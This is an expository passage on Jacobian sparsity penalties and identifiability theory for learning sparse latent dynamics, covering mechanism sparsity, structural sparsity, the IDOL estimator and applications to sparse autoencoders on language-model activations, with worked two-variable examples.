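# Jacobian sparsity penalties and simpler estimators for learning sparse latent dynamics

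## Sparse latent dynamics and what a Jacobian records

A latent variable model explains data using variables that are not observed directly. In a video, for example, the positions of objects are latent variables because they determine the pixels but are not stored in the file. Latent dynamics are the rules by which these variables change from one step to the next, and the dynamics are sparse when each variable depends on only a few others. Researchers have fitted sparse latent dynamics to simulated time series, recordings of human movement and the activations of language models, which are the vectors of numbers a network computes at each layer as it reads text. They usually want to learn both the latent variables and the graph of influences among them. This joint task is called causal representation learning, and *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*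 (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field.

### The model

The basic version has two equations:

$$z_t = f(z_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_t = g(z_t).$$

The vector $z_t$ holds the latent variables at step $t$. The transition function $f$ maps them from one step to the next, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise, independent across variables and steps. The decoder $g$, often called the mixing function, maps the latent variables to the observation $x_t$. An analyst sees only the sequence of observations and must infer $z$, $f$ and $g$ from it.

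Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, illustrate a sparse $f$ with a scene of three objects: a tree, a robot and a ball. Each object's position depends on its own previous position. Nothing else affects the tree. The robot stops when it hits the tree, and the ball bounces off the tree and moves when the robot hits it. The scene therefore has six of nine possible dependencies. Only three are absent here, but the number of possible dependencies grows with the square of the number of variables, and in many systems the number of real ones grows far more slowly. Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, give the example of the human skeleton, where the joints are the latent variables and have few connections among them.

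A sparse $g$ is a separate assumption: each observed coordinate depends on only a few latent variables, however the latent variables affect one another. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) and Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, make this assumption for data that need not be ordered in time. (Independent component analysis, or ICA, recovers independent sources from mixtures of them.) *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) describes methods of this kind as ordinary data fitting plus a term that rewards a sparse derivative of $g$. It considers their weak assumptions about the latent variables to be their main advantage, since one of them does not require statistical independence at all.

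The two equations include time-delayed edges, which run from latent variables at earlier steps to those at the present step, but not instantaneous edges, which run among latent variables at the same step. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) also exclude instantaneous edges in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, an extended version of the work on the tree and the robot. They argue that no physical influence is instantaneous if one samples often enough, but acknowledge that slow sampling can make some influences appear instantaneous. The argument is weaker for text, where a step is one token (a word or a piece of a word) and there is nothing to sample between two tokens.

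### Why activations call for both variables and edges

The usual tool for finding variables inside a language model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that approximates an activation vector $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes $s = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}s + b_{\text{dec}}$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary entries, and the numbers in $s$ are the latent variables, or latents. Training reduces the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping most of $s$ at zero, for example by penalising the sum of the absolute values in $s$ or by using TopK, an activation rule that keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*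 (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary of about 32,000 entries as typical for activations with 1,000 coordinates, and uses $k = 32$ in its experiments.

An SAE makes the values of its latents sparse, but this does not imply sparse dependence, where each latent affects only a few other variables. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* (Rhodes and Lee, 2021) draws this distinction for image models, where a code can be mostly zeros while each active latent still changes every pixel. Similarly, a language model's SAE may have only 32 active latents at a token, but standard SAE training does not limit how many other latents each of them influences at the next token or layer.

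This matters for understanding what the network does. Farnik and colleagues compare a program function that takes 5 arguments with one that takes 32,000. Even if every argument of the longer one had a clear name, a reader would have no hope of following it. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that SAEs treat features as isolated items and so miss how one leads to another. Its method, which fits a graph along with the features, found a link in American legal text from a feature for "appeals" to a later feature for "affirmed", the word a higher court uses when it upholds a ruling.

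A graph describes relations among particular coordinates, so its edges are not useful unless the learned variables are trustworthy. If each learned coordinate mixes several real ones, a sparse system will generally look dense. Researchers are therefore interested in identifiability, the property that every model fitting the data distribution has the same latent variables, up to their order and a separate rescaling or transformation of each.

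### The Jacobian, its support and its size

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at one point. For the transition function its entries are

$$J_{ij}(z) = \frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j}.$$

If $z_j$ changes by a small amount $\delta$, the next value of variable $i$ changes by about $J_{ij}\,\delta$. The rows of $J$ correspond to the variables being influenced, and the columns to the variables influencing them.

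Zheng and Zhang define the support of a matrix as the set of positions $(i,j)$ where it is non-zero. For a matrix that varies from point to point, as a Jacobian can, they include every position where the entry is non-zero at one or more points. This definition matches a graph of which outputs depend on which inputs. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, for a continuously differentiable function, output $i$ does not depend on input $j$ if and only if $J_{ij}$ is zero at every point.

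Requiring a Jacobian entry to be zero at every point is a strong condition, as one of Rhodes and Lee's datasets shows. It consists of small images of three black dots, and the latent variables are the dots' coordinates. In any one image, moving a dot slightly changes only the pixels around it, so the decoder's Jacobian is almost all zeros. But each dot can travel anywhere in the frame, so over the whole dataset every pixel depends on every dot and the support is full. Rhodes and Lee therefore claim only local disentanglement for their method, meaning that a latent may follow one dot in one region of the latent space and a different dot elsewhere. A zero in a Jacobian at a single point is weak evidence that an edge is missing, unless there is separate reason to think the function is close to linear.

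L0 and L1 both measure how sparse a matrix is. L0 is the number of non-zero entries, which for a graph is the number of edges. L1 is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. L0 is the quantity of interest, but a small change to a non-zero entry doesn't change the count, so gradient descent can't use L0 to find a direction that lowers the loss. Most methods use L1 instead because it falls steadily as an entry shrinks, although it depends on the size of the entries as well as how many are non-zero.

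### A system with two variables

For a linear transition $z_t = A z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ there is no difference between one point and every point. Output $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} z_j$, its derivative with respect to $z_j$ is $A_{ij}$, and the value of $z$ has dropped out. The Jacobian is $A$ itself, everywhere, and the edges of the graph are the non-zero entries of $A$. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

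Written out, the first variable follows $z_{t,1} = 0.9\,z_{t-1,1} + \varepsilon_{t,1}$ and the second follows $z_{t,2} = 0.4\,z_{t-1,1} + 0.3\,z_{t-1,2} + \varepsilon_{t,2}$. The graph has three edges:

```
  step t-1               step t

    z1 ------- 0.9 ------> z1
       \
        `----- 0.4 ----.
                        \
    z2 ------- 0.3 ------> z2
```

The first variable persists strongly, the second persists weakly, and the first drives the second. The zero in the top right corner means there is no edge from the second variable back to the first. L0 is 3 and L1 is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.6. Shrinking the 0.4 to 0.04 would lower L1 to 1.24 but leave L0 at 3, because L0 counts every nonzero entry regardless of its size.

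$A$ records direct influence over one step. Noise aside, raising the first variable by 1 increases the second by 0.4 after one step, 0.48 after two and 0.47 after three. The later values differ from 0.4 because part of the effect comes through the first variable's own persistence. Raising the second variable has no effect on the first at any step.

Instantaneous edges make the Jacobian harder to interpret. Suppose the second variable also receives 0.5 times the present value of the first. The first variable's past value then affects the second both directly (0.4) and through the first variable's present value (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), so the total derivative across the step is 0.85. Without the direct edge, the derivative would still be 0.45, which looks like a time-delayed edge even though none exists. Song and colleagues avoid this confusion by putting time-delayed coefficients in one matrix,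 $B$, and instantaneous ones in another, $M$. With one lag, their model is $z_t = B z_{t-1} + M z_t + \varepsilon_t$. They require the graph of $M$ to have no cycles.

To judge whether a method has found the right variables, researchers mostly use the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation between true latent $i$ and learned latent $j$, for $d$ latents in all. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|C_{i,\pi(i)}\right|,$$

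where $\pi$ runs over all ways of pairing true with learned latents. The maximum makes the order of the latents irrelevant, the absolute value does the same for their sign, and a perfect score is 1. Middling scores flatter a method. Take two independent latents of equal variance and rotate them by 45 degrees, so that each learned variable is an even blend of both true ones. Every correlation is then 0.71 in absolute value, and so is the MCC, although neither variable has been found. A linear regression from learned to true latents would meanwhile fit perfectly. Lachapelle and colleagues report both measures for this reason, and most of the methods they compared with their own did well on the regression and badly on MCC. Computing MCC also requires the true latents, which restricts it to simulations and other data whose latent variables are known.

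### Four places to impose sparsity

The most direct approach is to fit $f$ or $g$ as a neural network, compute its Jacobian at the data points and add the Jacobian's L1 norm to the training loss. Li and colleagues do this for transitions, and Rhodes and Lee do it for a decoder. The penalty acts on the quantity that defines the graph, but only at the points used in training, and computing the Jacobian takes extra compute.

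A mask applies sparsity earlier, to the inputs of the transition function. In the 2021 method of Lachapelle and colleagues, each output of the function has its own row of switches, which multiply the inputs before they enter the function. Setting a switch to zero makes the matching Jacobian entry zero at every point, including points that never occur in the data, but setting it to one doesn't guarantee a nonzero entry, because the output may still not depend on that input. The method penalizes the number of switches set to one, an L0 count that becomes trainable when the switches are random and the method learns their probabilities.

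Penalising the weights of the network is cheaper still, but the link to the graph is loose. Rhodes and Lee point out that a product of sparse matrices need not be sparse, and two small linear layers are enough to show it:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

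In the left-hand network, every output depends on every input even though half the weights in each of the two layers are zero. The right-hand network has no zero weights, but its two layers cancel so that no variable influences another. A penalty on weights would favor the left-hand network, even though its graph is denser.

The last option is to fit a less flexible, linear model with an L1 penalty on its coefficients, as Song and colleagues do. The coefficients are the Jacobian, so there is no derivative to compute. The risk then lies entirely in assuming that the dynamics are close enough to linear.

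For the two-variable system, the choice among the four approaches hardly matters. The derivative, the weights of a single linear layer and the coefficients are all the same matrix, with an L1 norm of 1.6, and the correct mask has ones in its three non-zero positions. They differ once $f$ has more than one layer or is nonlinear.

### Time and depth

In work on language models, "dynamics" can mean how activations change across time, from one token to the next at a fixed layer, or across depth, from one layer to the next at a fixed token. Song and colleagues study change across time, so their $z_{t-1}$ and $z_t$ belong to neighbouring tokens. In their experiments on a real model, the time-delayed edges reach back up to 20 tokens. Farnik and colleagues study change across depth with a Jacobian sparse autoencoder, a pair of SAEs on the input and output of one layer, trained so that the Jacobian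 between the two sets of latents is sparse.

Across depth, the function under study is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of the network whose weights anyone with access to the model can read. An edge describes a computation that the network carries out, as seen through the two SAEs. Across time, the transition function is a hypothesis about regularities in the activations. An edge from "appeals" to "affirmed" may reflect something the network computes, or only that court opinions tend to contain both words in that order.

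There is good evidence that the regularities exist. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that earlier activations predict a significant part of the variance in the activation at a given token. But it also reports that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rises steadily with position. This change in structure poses a difficulty for a model with one fixed $f$.

The two kinds of edge also cannot substitute for each other. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, an MLP processes each token separately, and a different component, attention, passes information between tokens. The Jacobian of an MLP layer therefore has no entry for the influence of "appeals" on a later "affirmed".

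## When sparsity makes latent variables recoverable

A model can fit every observation perfectly and still have the wrong latent variables. Let $v$ be any smooth, invertible function on the latent space. Replace $z$ with $\hat z = v^{-1}(z)$ and the decoder $g$ with $\hat g = g \circ v$. Then $\hat g(\hat z) = g(v(v^{-1}(z))) = g(z)$, so the new model produces exactly the same observations. Its transition function applies $v$ to recover the old variables, then the old transition function, then $v^{-1}$. Conversely, Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if two models with smooth, invertible decoders give the observations the same distribution, some $v$ of this kind relates them. Without further assumptions, data therefore determine the latent variables only up to a smooth, invertible function.

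Independence alone is not enough to recover latent variables. For data without an order in time, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that independent latents cannot be recovered from a general nonlinear mixture of them. Lachapelle and colleagues start from this result in their 2021 paper. In a time series, the transition noise is independent across variables, which rules out many distortions of the latents because they would make the noise terms depend on one another. It does not rule out rotations when the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, because rotating such noise leaves its distribution unchanged.

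### A rotation that adds edges

Take two latents that do not influence each other, with $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.3)$ and Gaussian noise of equal variance. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new variables are $w_1 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $w_2 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. With $R$ for the rotation matrix, the new variables follow

$$w_t = RAR^{\top} w_{t-1} + R\varepsilon_t, \qquad RAR^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

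The rotated noise has the same distribution as the original noise, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation gives the same observations, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. But the rotation increases the number of edges in the graph from two to four and the L1 norm from 1.2 to 1.8. Choosing the sparser model therefore recovers the original axes.

After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the L1 norm is $1.2 + 0.6\,|\sin 2\theta|$. It is smallest at the original axes and at quarter turns, which only swap the two variables and perhaps flip a sign. A rotation of one degree raises the L1 norm only from 1.2 to about 1.22, but it raises the edge count from 2 to 4.

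The preference for sparsity helps here because the two latents persist to different degrees. If they persisted equally, with $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.5, 0.5)$, then $RAR^{\top}$ would equal $A$ for every rotation $R$. Every choice of axes would give two edges and an L1 norm of 1.0, so a preference for sparsity could not distinguish them. When the values are nearly equal, such as 0.5 and 0.45, the L1 norm ranges only from 0.95 at the right axes to 1.00 at the worst ones, a gap that sampling error in a small dataset could easily hide.

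Preferring sparse models can also lead to the wrong variables. If the true matrix had been the dense one with entries 0.6 and 0.3, the same search would still have returned $\mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.3)$. In Lachapelle and colleagues' general version of this example, a rotation turns any symmetric transition matrix into a diagonal one, however many edges it had. Identifiability theorems therefore need assumptions about the true system as well as a preference for sparse models.

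### Sparse transitions

Lachapelle and colleagues call their principle mechanism sparsity. Their 2021 theorem covers a family of noise distributions whose main example is Gaussian noise with a fixed variance. For that case, its premises are these:

- The decoder is smooth and invertible on its range, and the analyst knows the number of latents.
- Given the past, the latents at one step are independent, so there are no instantaneous edges.
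- The learned model reproduces the distribution of the observations exactly.
- The transition function varies enough. Its values do not all lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension, and its Jacobian, taken at different points, yields as many linearly independent matrices as the true graph has edges.
- The learned graph has no more edges than the true one.
- The true graph satisfies a graphical criterion.

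The premises other than the last, the graphical criterion, are enough to recover the graph up to a relabelling of the latents. If that criterion also holds, each learned latent is a shifted and rescaled copy of one true latent.

The premise on the Jacobian is easy to pass over, but it does a great deal of work. Consider the system from the previous section, in which the first variable drives the second, with Gaussian noise of equal variance. Rotate it to $w_1 = (3z_1 + 2z_2)/\sqrt{13}$ and $w_2 = (-2z_1 + 3z_2)/\sqrt{13}$. The transition matrix changes as follows:

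$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & -0.4 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both models fit any data equally well and have three edges, the fewest that any rotation achieves, so counting edges cannot distinguish them. Yet the more persistent variable drives the less persistent one in the first model, and the direction is reversed in the second. The theorem does not apply because a linear transition has one constant Jacobian and so supplies only one independent matrix, while the theorem requires three for three edges. Lachapelle and colleagues describe such a transition as "too simple" for their theory. The theorem's premise is sufficient but not necessary, since $\mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.3)$ also violates it and sparsity still finds the right axes. But a linear method cannot rely on this theorem and needs its own identifiability argument, such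 as Song and colleagues' proposition.

Simulations also indicate that this premise matters. Lachapelle and colleagues generated data that broke one assumption or another and found that a sparsity penalty still improved the MCC, though by less than when the assumptions held. The exception was temporal data in which the transition varied too little.

The graphical criterion concerns the pattern of the edges. Write $\mathrm{Pa}_i$ for the parents of latent $i$, the latents that influence its next value, and $\mathrm{Ch}_i$ for its children, the latents whose next values it influences. Without outside influences on the system, the criterion in the extended paper of Lachapelle and colleagues is that, for every $i$,

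$$\Big(\bigcap_{j \in \mathrm{Ch}_i} \mathrm{Pa}_j\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcap_{j \in \mathrm{Pa}_i} \mathrm{Ch}_j\Big) = \{i\}.$$

In words, no other latent influences everything that $i$ influences while also being influenced by everything that influences $i$. The scene with the tree, the robot and the ball satisfies this condition. The robot's children are the robot and the ball, whose common parents are the tree and the robot. The robot's parents are the tree and the robot, whose common children are the robot and the ball. Only the robot is both a common parent and a common child. Any graph satisfies the condition if every latent influences its own next value and no two latents influence each other in both directions.

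If the robot now follows the ball, the graph gains an edge from the ball to the robot. The two objects then have the same parents and the same children, so the criterion fails for both. The earlier theorem gave no guarantee for such a graph, but the extended one guarantees partial disentanglement, meaning that some latents are separated while others stay mixed. A learned coordinate that corresponds to latent $i$ can also contain latent $j$ only if every parent of $i$ is a parent of $j$ and every child of $i$ is a child of $j$. The tree therefore has its own coordinate, while the robot's and the ball's coordinates may each mix the two positions.

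Observed actions can separate the latent variables further. Suppose the analyst also records the commands from a remote control that moves only the robot. By the same theory, sparsity in the action's effects then gives the robot a coordinate that contains none of the ball's position, although the ball's coordinate may still contain some of the robot's. An action helps because it affects few latent variables, and the analyst does not need to know in advance which ones.

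The extended theory also drops the restriction to particular noise distributions, but its general theorem compares values of the transition's derivatives with the relevant past and present latents held fixed, so something else must vary. In a model with one lag and no actions, nothing else can vary, and the theorem does not apply if the graph has more than one edge. It applies if, for example, the influence of the previous step depends on the state two steps back. For the one-lag model described at the start, the older theorem for Gaussian noise is more useful.

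### Sparse decoders

The theorems on transitions allow a completely dense decoder, but *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* places its sparsity assumption on the decoder. It also assumes that the latents are statistically independent, the decoder is smooth and invertible, and the learned model matches the data distribution. The decoder's Jacobian must vary enough that, for each observed coordinate, the corresponding row, taken at different points, spans every direction its support allows. The support of the learned Jacobian must have no more entries than the true support.

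The premise about the true graph is called structural sparsity. For each latent there must be some set of observed coordinates that have this latent, and no other, in common. A small example has three observations and three latents:

| Observation | Latents it depends on |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $z_1, z_2$ |
| $x_2$ | $z_2, z_3$ |
| $x_3$ | $z_1, z_3$ |

The observations $x_1$ and $x_3$ share only $z_1$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share only $z_2$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ share only $z_3$. Each observation depends on two latents, but the overlaps isolate each latent. The condition fails if one latent affects every observation that another latent affects. For example, if $x_3$ depended on all three latents and $x_2$ only on $z_2$, every observation that depends on $z_1$ would also depend on $z_2$.

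The condition is equivalent to requiring that, for every ordered pair of latents, some observation depends on the first and not the second. This is demanding for images. In the pictures of moving dots that Rhodes and Lee used, each pixel depends on each dot somewhere in the dataset, so no pair has such an observation, even though the Jacobian is almost all zeros at any single image. Sparsity at each point is not enough because the theorem's condition applies to the support over all points.

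Zheng and Zhang generalise the result to data with more observed coordinates than latents, which is the usual case. They also allow some latents to violate structural sparsity or depend on one another, if their distribution changes enough across settings to make up for the missing structure. Where latents form dependent groups, the guarantee can apply to whole groups and leave the variables inside each group mixed.

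A sparse decoder is hard to reconcile with the usual view of language model activations, because SAE dictionary entries generally have non-zero values in all coordinates. A sparse transition avoids this conflict because it does not constrain individual coordinates.

### Instantaneous edges

Li and colleagues' framework, IDOL, allows latents to influence one another within a time step. It replaces the directed graph with a Markov network, in which two variables share an undirected edge unless they are independent given all the others. Two variables share an edge if one directly influences the other, or if both influence a third, because two causes of the same variable become informative about each other once that variable is known.

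The theorems assume a smooth density that is positive everywhere, an invertible decoder without observation noise, and sufficient variability. To state the last of these, let $p$ be the density of the present latents given the previous ones. For each past latent $z_{t-1,m}$, collect these derivatives into one vector:

$$\frac{\partial^3 \log p}{\partial z_{t,i}^2\,\partial z_{t-1,m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 \log p}{\partial z_{t,i}\,\partial z_{t-1,m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial^3 \log p}{\partial z_{t,i}\,\partial z_{t,j}\,\partial z_{t-1,m}}.$$

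The first two kinds have one entry for each of the $n$ present latents, and the third has one for each edge between them. With $|M|$ edges, the vector has $2n + |M|$ entries. Changing the past latent must produce that many linearly independent vectors. A chain of three latents has two edges, so it needs eight such vectors.

This premise excludes the familiar case of additive Gaussian noise with constant variance. In that case, the second derivative of $\log p$ with respect to a latent that has no instantaneous children is constant, so its derivative with respect to the past is zero everywhere. One entry of the vector is therefore always zero, and there cannot be as many independent vectors as the premise requires. Neither theory contains the other. Mechanism sparsity covers Gaussian noise of constant variance but forbids instantaneous edges, while IDOL allows those edges but requires the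 past to change the shape or spread of the distribution as well as its centre.

Theorem 2 of IDOL adds a sparsity condition. An intimate neighbour of a latent is a neighbour that also shares an edge with all of that latent's other neighbours. If no latent at the present step has an intimate neighbour, a model that matches the data distribution with the fewest edges recovers the Markov network and each latent, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each latent. A latent with intimate neighbours can still meet the condition if it has a direct child with none.

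The following system shows how neighbouring time steps help. Within each step $z_1$ affects $z_2$ and $z_2$ affects $z_3$, and only $z_1$ and $z_3$ remember their own past:

```
  step t-1        step t        step t+1

     z1 ----------> z1 ----------> z1
     |              |              |
     v              v              v
     z2             z2             z2
     |              |              |
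     v              v              v
     z3 ----------> z3 ----------> z3
```

At step $t$ alone, $z_2$ is the only neighbour of $z_1$ and the only neighbour of $z_3$. It counts as an intimate neighbour of both, because neither has another neighbour that $z_2$ could lack an edge to. Including the previous value of $z_1$ fixes this for $z_1$, because that value is a neighbour of $z_1$ but not of $z_2$. The previous value of $z_3$ doesn't help $z_3$ in the same way, because it and the present $z_2$ both affect the present $z_3$ and so share an edge in the Markov network. The next value of $z_3$ does help, because it has no edge to the present $z_2$. With the previous and next steps included, no latent at step $t$ has an intimate neighbour.

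A longer window makes the sufficient variability condition harder to satisfy. Three latents over three steps need 18 independent vectors plus one for each edge in the window, according to the general formula in the appendix of Li and colleagues. This system has 12 such edges, two of them from shared effects, so it needs 30 vectors. The paper states Theorem 2 for three steps in its main text but for two in its appendix. Shorter windows suffice in some graphs, and without instantaneous edges no latent has intimate neighbours given the past.

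A Markov network does not show the direction of influence. For delayed edges, the direction is known because the past affects the future. For instantaneous edges, Theorem 3 requires any two latents that share an edge within a step to have different sets of time-delayed parents. In the system above, $z_1$ has its own past as a delayed parent and $z_2$ has none. If $z_1$ affects $z_2$, the past of $z_1$ and the present $z_2$ are independent given the present $z_1$. If $z_2$ affected $z_1$ instead, the past of $z_1$ and the present $z_2$ would both cause the present $z_1$ and would be dependent given it, so the data can distinguish the two directions. If the previous values of both latents affected both present values, the two directions would imply the same independences, and the theorem would not determine which is correct.

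### Taking the model with the fewest edges

The proofs share one step. It is easiest to see for sparse transitions with Gaussian noise, after rescaling the latents so that the noise has variance 1. The function $v$ from learned to true latents is then linear apart from a shift, so its Jacobian $J_v$ is a constant matrix, and the Jacobians of the two transition functions satisfy

$$J_{\hat f} = J_v^{\top} J_f\, J_v.$$

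Since $v$ is invertible, the determinant of $J_v$ is not zero. The determinant is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and column, so at least one product has only non-zero entries. That product pairs each true latent $i$ with a learned coordinate $\pi(i)$ that the latent depends on. Lachapelle et al. and Li et al. both rely on this pairing.

Next, take a true edge from $j$ to $i$. Because $J_f$ varies enough, a weighted sum of its values at different points gives the matrix with a 1 at position $(i,j)$ and zeros elsewhere. The same weighted sum of the learned Jacobians has the product of two non-zero entries of $J_v$ at position $(\pi(i), \pi(j))$, so the learned graph must have an edge there. A model that fits the data can therefore add edges but cannot lose any. This argument does not apply to the linear examples because a constant Jacobian never isolates a single edge,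 so the contributions of several edges can cancel.

The true model fits the distribution, so a model with the fewest edges among all those that fit has no more edges than the true model. It also contains a counterpart of every true edge, so its graph must be the true graph with its nodes relabeled. By choosing such a model, an analyst can satisfy the premise that the learned graph has no more edges than the true one without knowing the true number.

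Once the graphs match, they limit how $v$ can mix the latents. If true latent $i$ also depended on the learned coordinate paired with $k$, the equation would imply that $k$ has every parent and child of $i$. If the true graph lacks any of those edges, $i$ cannot depend on that coordinate. The graphical criterion ensures that at least one such edge is missing for every pair of distinct latents.

For decoders, the same argument starts from $J_{\hat g} = J_g J_v$ and uses the rows of $J_g$. IDOL applies it to the Markov network. If two learned latents have no edge between them, certain products of derivatives must be zero. If the paired true latents had an edge, one of those products would have only non-zero factors, so the true latents cannot have an edge either. Again, the learned network can only have extra edges, and minimising the number of edges removes them.

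### What the theorems require of an estimator

These results concern which entries of a Jacobian are non-zero, and they constrain the learned model by its number of edges. None of them calls for an L1 penalty on the Jacobian. The theorems don't determine the scale of each latent, and rescaling a latent can change the L1 norm but not the number of edges.

Even at a fixed scale the two measures can disagree. Another rotation of the three-edge system has the transition matrix

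$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & -0.20 \\ 0.20 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix},$$

with entries rounded to two places. It has four edges, but its L1 norm is 1.6, exactly that of the true matrix, and so is the norm at every rotation between the two three-edge solutions. An L1 penalty gives no reason to prefer three edges to four here. In IDOL there is a further gap, because the theorem counts edges in the Markov network while the training loss penalises the Jacobians of functions that recover the noise from the latents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty restricts the network only "indirectly".

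Other estimators can meet the condition at least as directly. Lachapelle and colleagues penalize the number of non-zero entries in a mask, and their extended paper caps that number instead. In a linear model, the non-zero coefficients are the edges. A theorem's guarantee can apply to either kind of estimator if the true system satisfies the theorem's premises and belongs to the model class, because the proofs do not depend on how one searches for the sparsest model.

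The model class matters because the proof assumes a perfect fit. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that a variational autoencoder (a network that learns an approximate distribution over the latents along with a decoder) achieves this only if the model can express the true process, the approximate distribution can match the true one, the dataset is large enough, and training finds the global optimum. A linear model of strongly nonlinear dynamics fails the first condition. Its sparsest version may still predict well, but the proof no longer rules out that it has dropped a true edge or mixed two latents.

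## Penalising the Jacobian of a learned transition or decoder

Li and colleagues pair IDOL's theorems with an estimator that penalises derivatives directly. The estimator is a variational autoencoder with an added set of small networks that run the transition in reverse to calculate which noise values must have produced the latents. The sparsity penalty applies to the derivatives of these networks.

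### The IDOL estimator

Training improves the decoder's reconstruction of the observations while keeping the encoder's distribution over the latents close to a prior, which is the model's distribution over the latents without any observations. A basic variational autoencoder uses a fixed Gaussian as the prior, but IDOL uses the latent dynamics, so training must also fit the prior.

A transition function takes the past latents, any instantaneous parents and a noise value, and returns the present latent. Each reverse network $r_i$ solves for the noise instead:

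$$\hat\epsilon_{t,i} = r_i(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t-1}).$$

The hats mark estimates. IDOL treats the noise values as independent Gaussians, and the change-of-variables formula converts their density into a density for the latents:

$$\log p(\hat z_t \mid \hat z_{t-1}) = \sum_i \log p(\hat\epsilon_{t,i}) + \sum_i \log\left|\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial \hat z_{t,i}}\right|.$$

If a single latent follows $z_t = 0.9\,z_{t-1} + 0.5\,\epsilon_t$ with standard Gaussian noise, the reverse function is $r = 2z_t - 1.8z_{t-1}$. When the latent moves from 1 to 1.4, the noise must have been 1. The standard Gaussian density at 1 is 0.24, and multiplying it by the derivative of $r$ with respect to $z_t$, which is 2, gives 0.48. This is the correct density at 1.4 for a Gaussian with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.5. Without the derivative term, $r$ could map every input to zero, where the Gaussian density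 is highest, and the prior would fit any latents equally well.

The formula needs only one derivative per latent because IDOL puts the latents within a step in a fixed order and lets each depend only on those before it. Any graph without cycles allows such an order.

To build the penalty, consider the map that leaves the past latents alone and replaces the present ones with noise. Its Jacobian has four blocks:

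$$\begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ J_d & J_e \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (J_d)_{ij} = \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial \hat z_{t-1,j}}, \qquad (J_e)_{ij} = \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial \hat z_{t,j}}.$$

The block $J_d$ contains the time-delayed influences. The off-diagonal entries of $J_e$ contain the instantaneous ones, while its diagonal entries reflect the scale of the noise and are not edges. Training minimises

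$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right) + \beta\left(\|J_d\|_1 + \|J_e\|_1\right),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's distribution, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far $q$ is from the prior), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the analyst chooses. (The published formula has a minus sign before $\alpha$. This must be a slip, because it would reward a poor match to the prior.)

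Li and colleagues include the penalty because independent noise alone may leave redundant edges in $r_i$. A flexible network can depend on a past latent that has no real influence, which distorts the estimated prior.

### Why the derivative of the noise shows the edges

With additive noise, as in the basic model, $z_t = f(z_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_t$ and therefore

$$r(z_t, z_{t-1}) = z_t - f(z_{t-1}), \qquad J_d = -J_f, \qquad J_e = I.$$

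The derivative of $r$ with respect to the past latents is minus the Jacobian of the transition function. The L1 norm ignores signs, so penalising $J_d$ is the same as penalising $J_f$. In the two-variable system from the first section, $J_d = -A$ and the L1 norm of $J_d$ is again 1.6.

For noise that enters in another way, differentiating the identity that defines $r_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial z_{t-1,j}} = -\,\frac{\partial f_i/\partial z_{t-1,j}}{\partial f_i/\partial \epsilon_i}.$$

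The zeros are in the same places as before, but each row now depends on how strongly the noise affects that latent. In the single-latent example, the transition has derivative 0.9 and the noise has coefficient 0.5, so the entry is −0.9/0.5 = −1.8. The same influence is therefore penalised more in latents with little noise.

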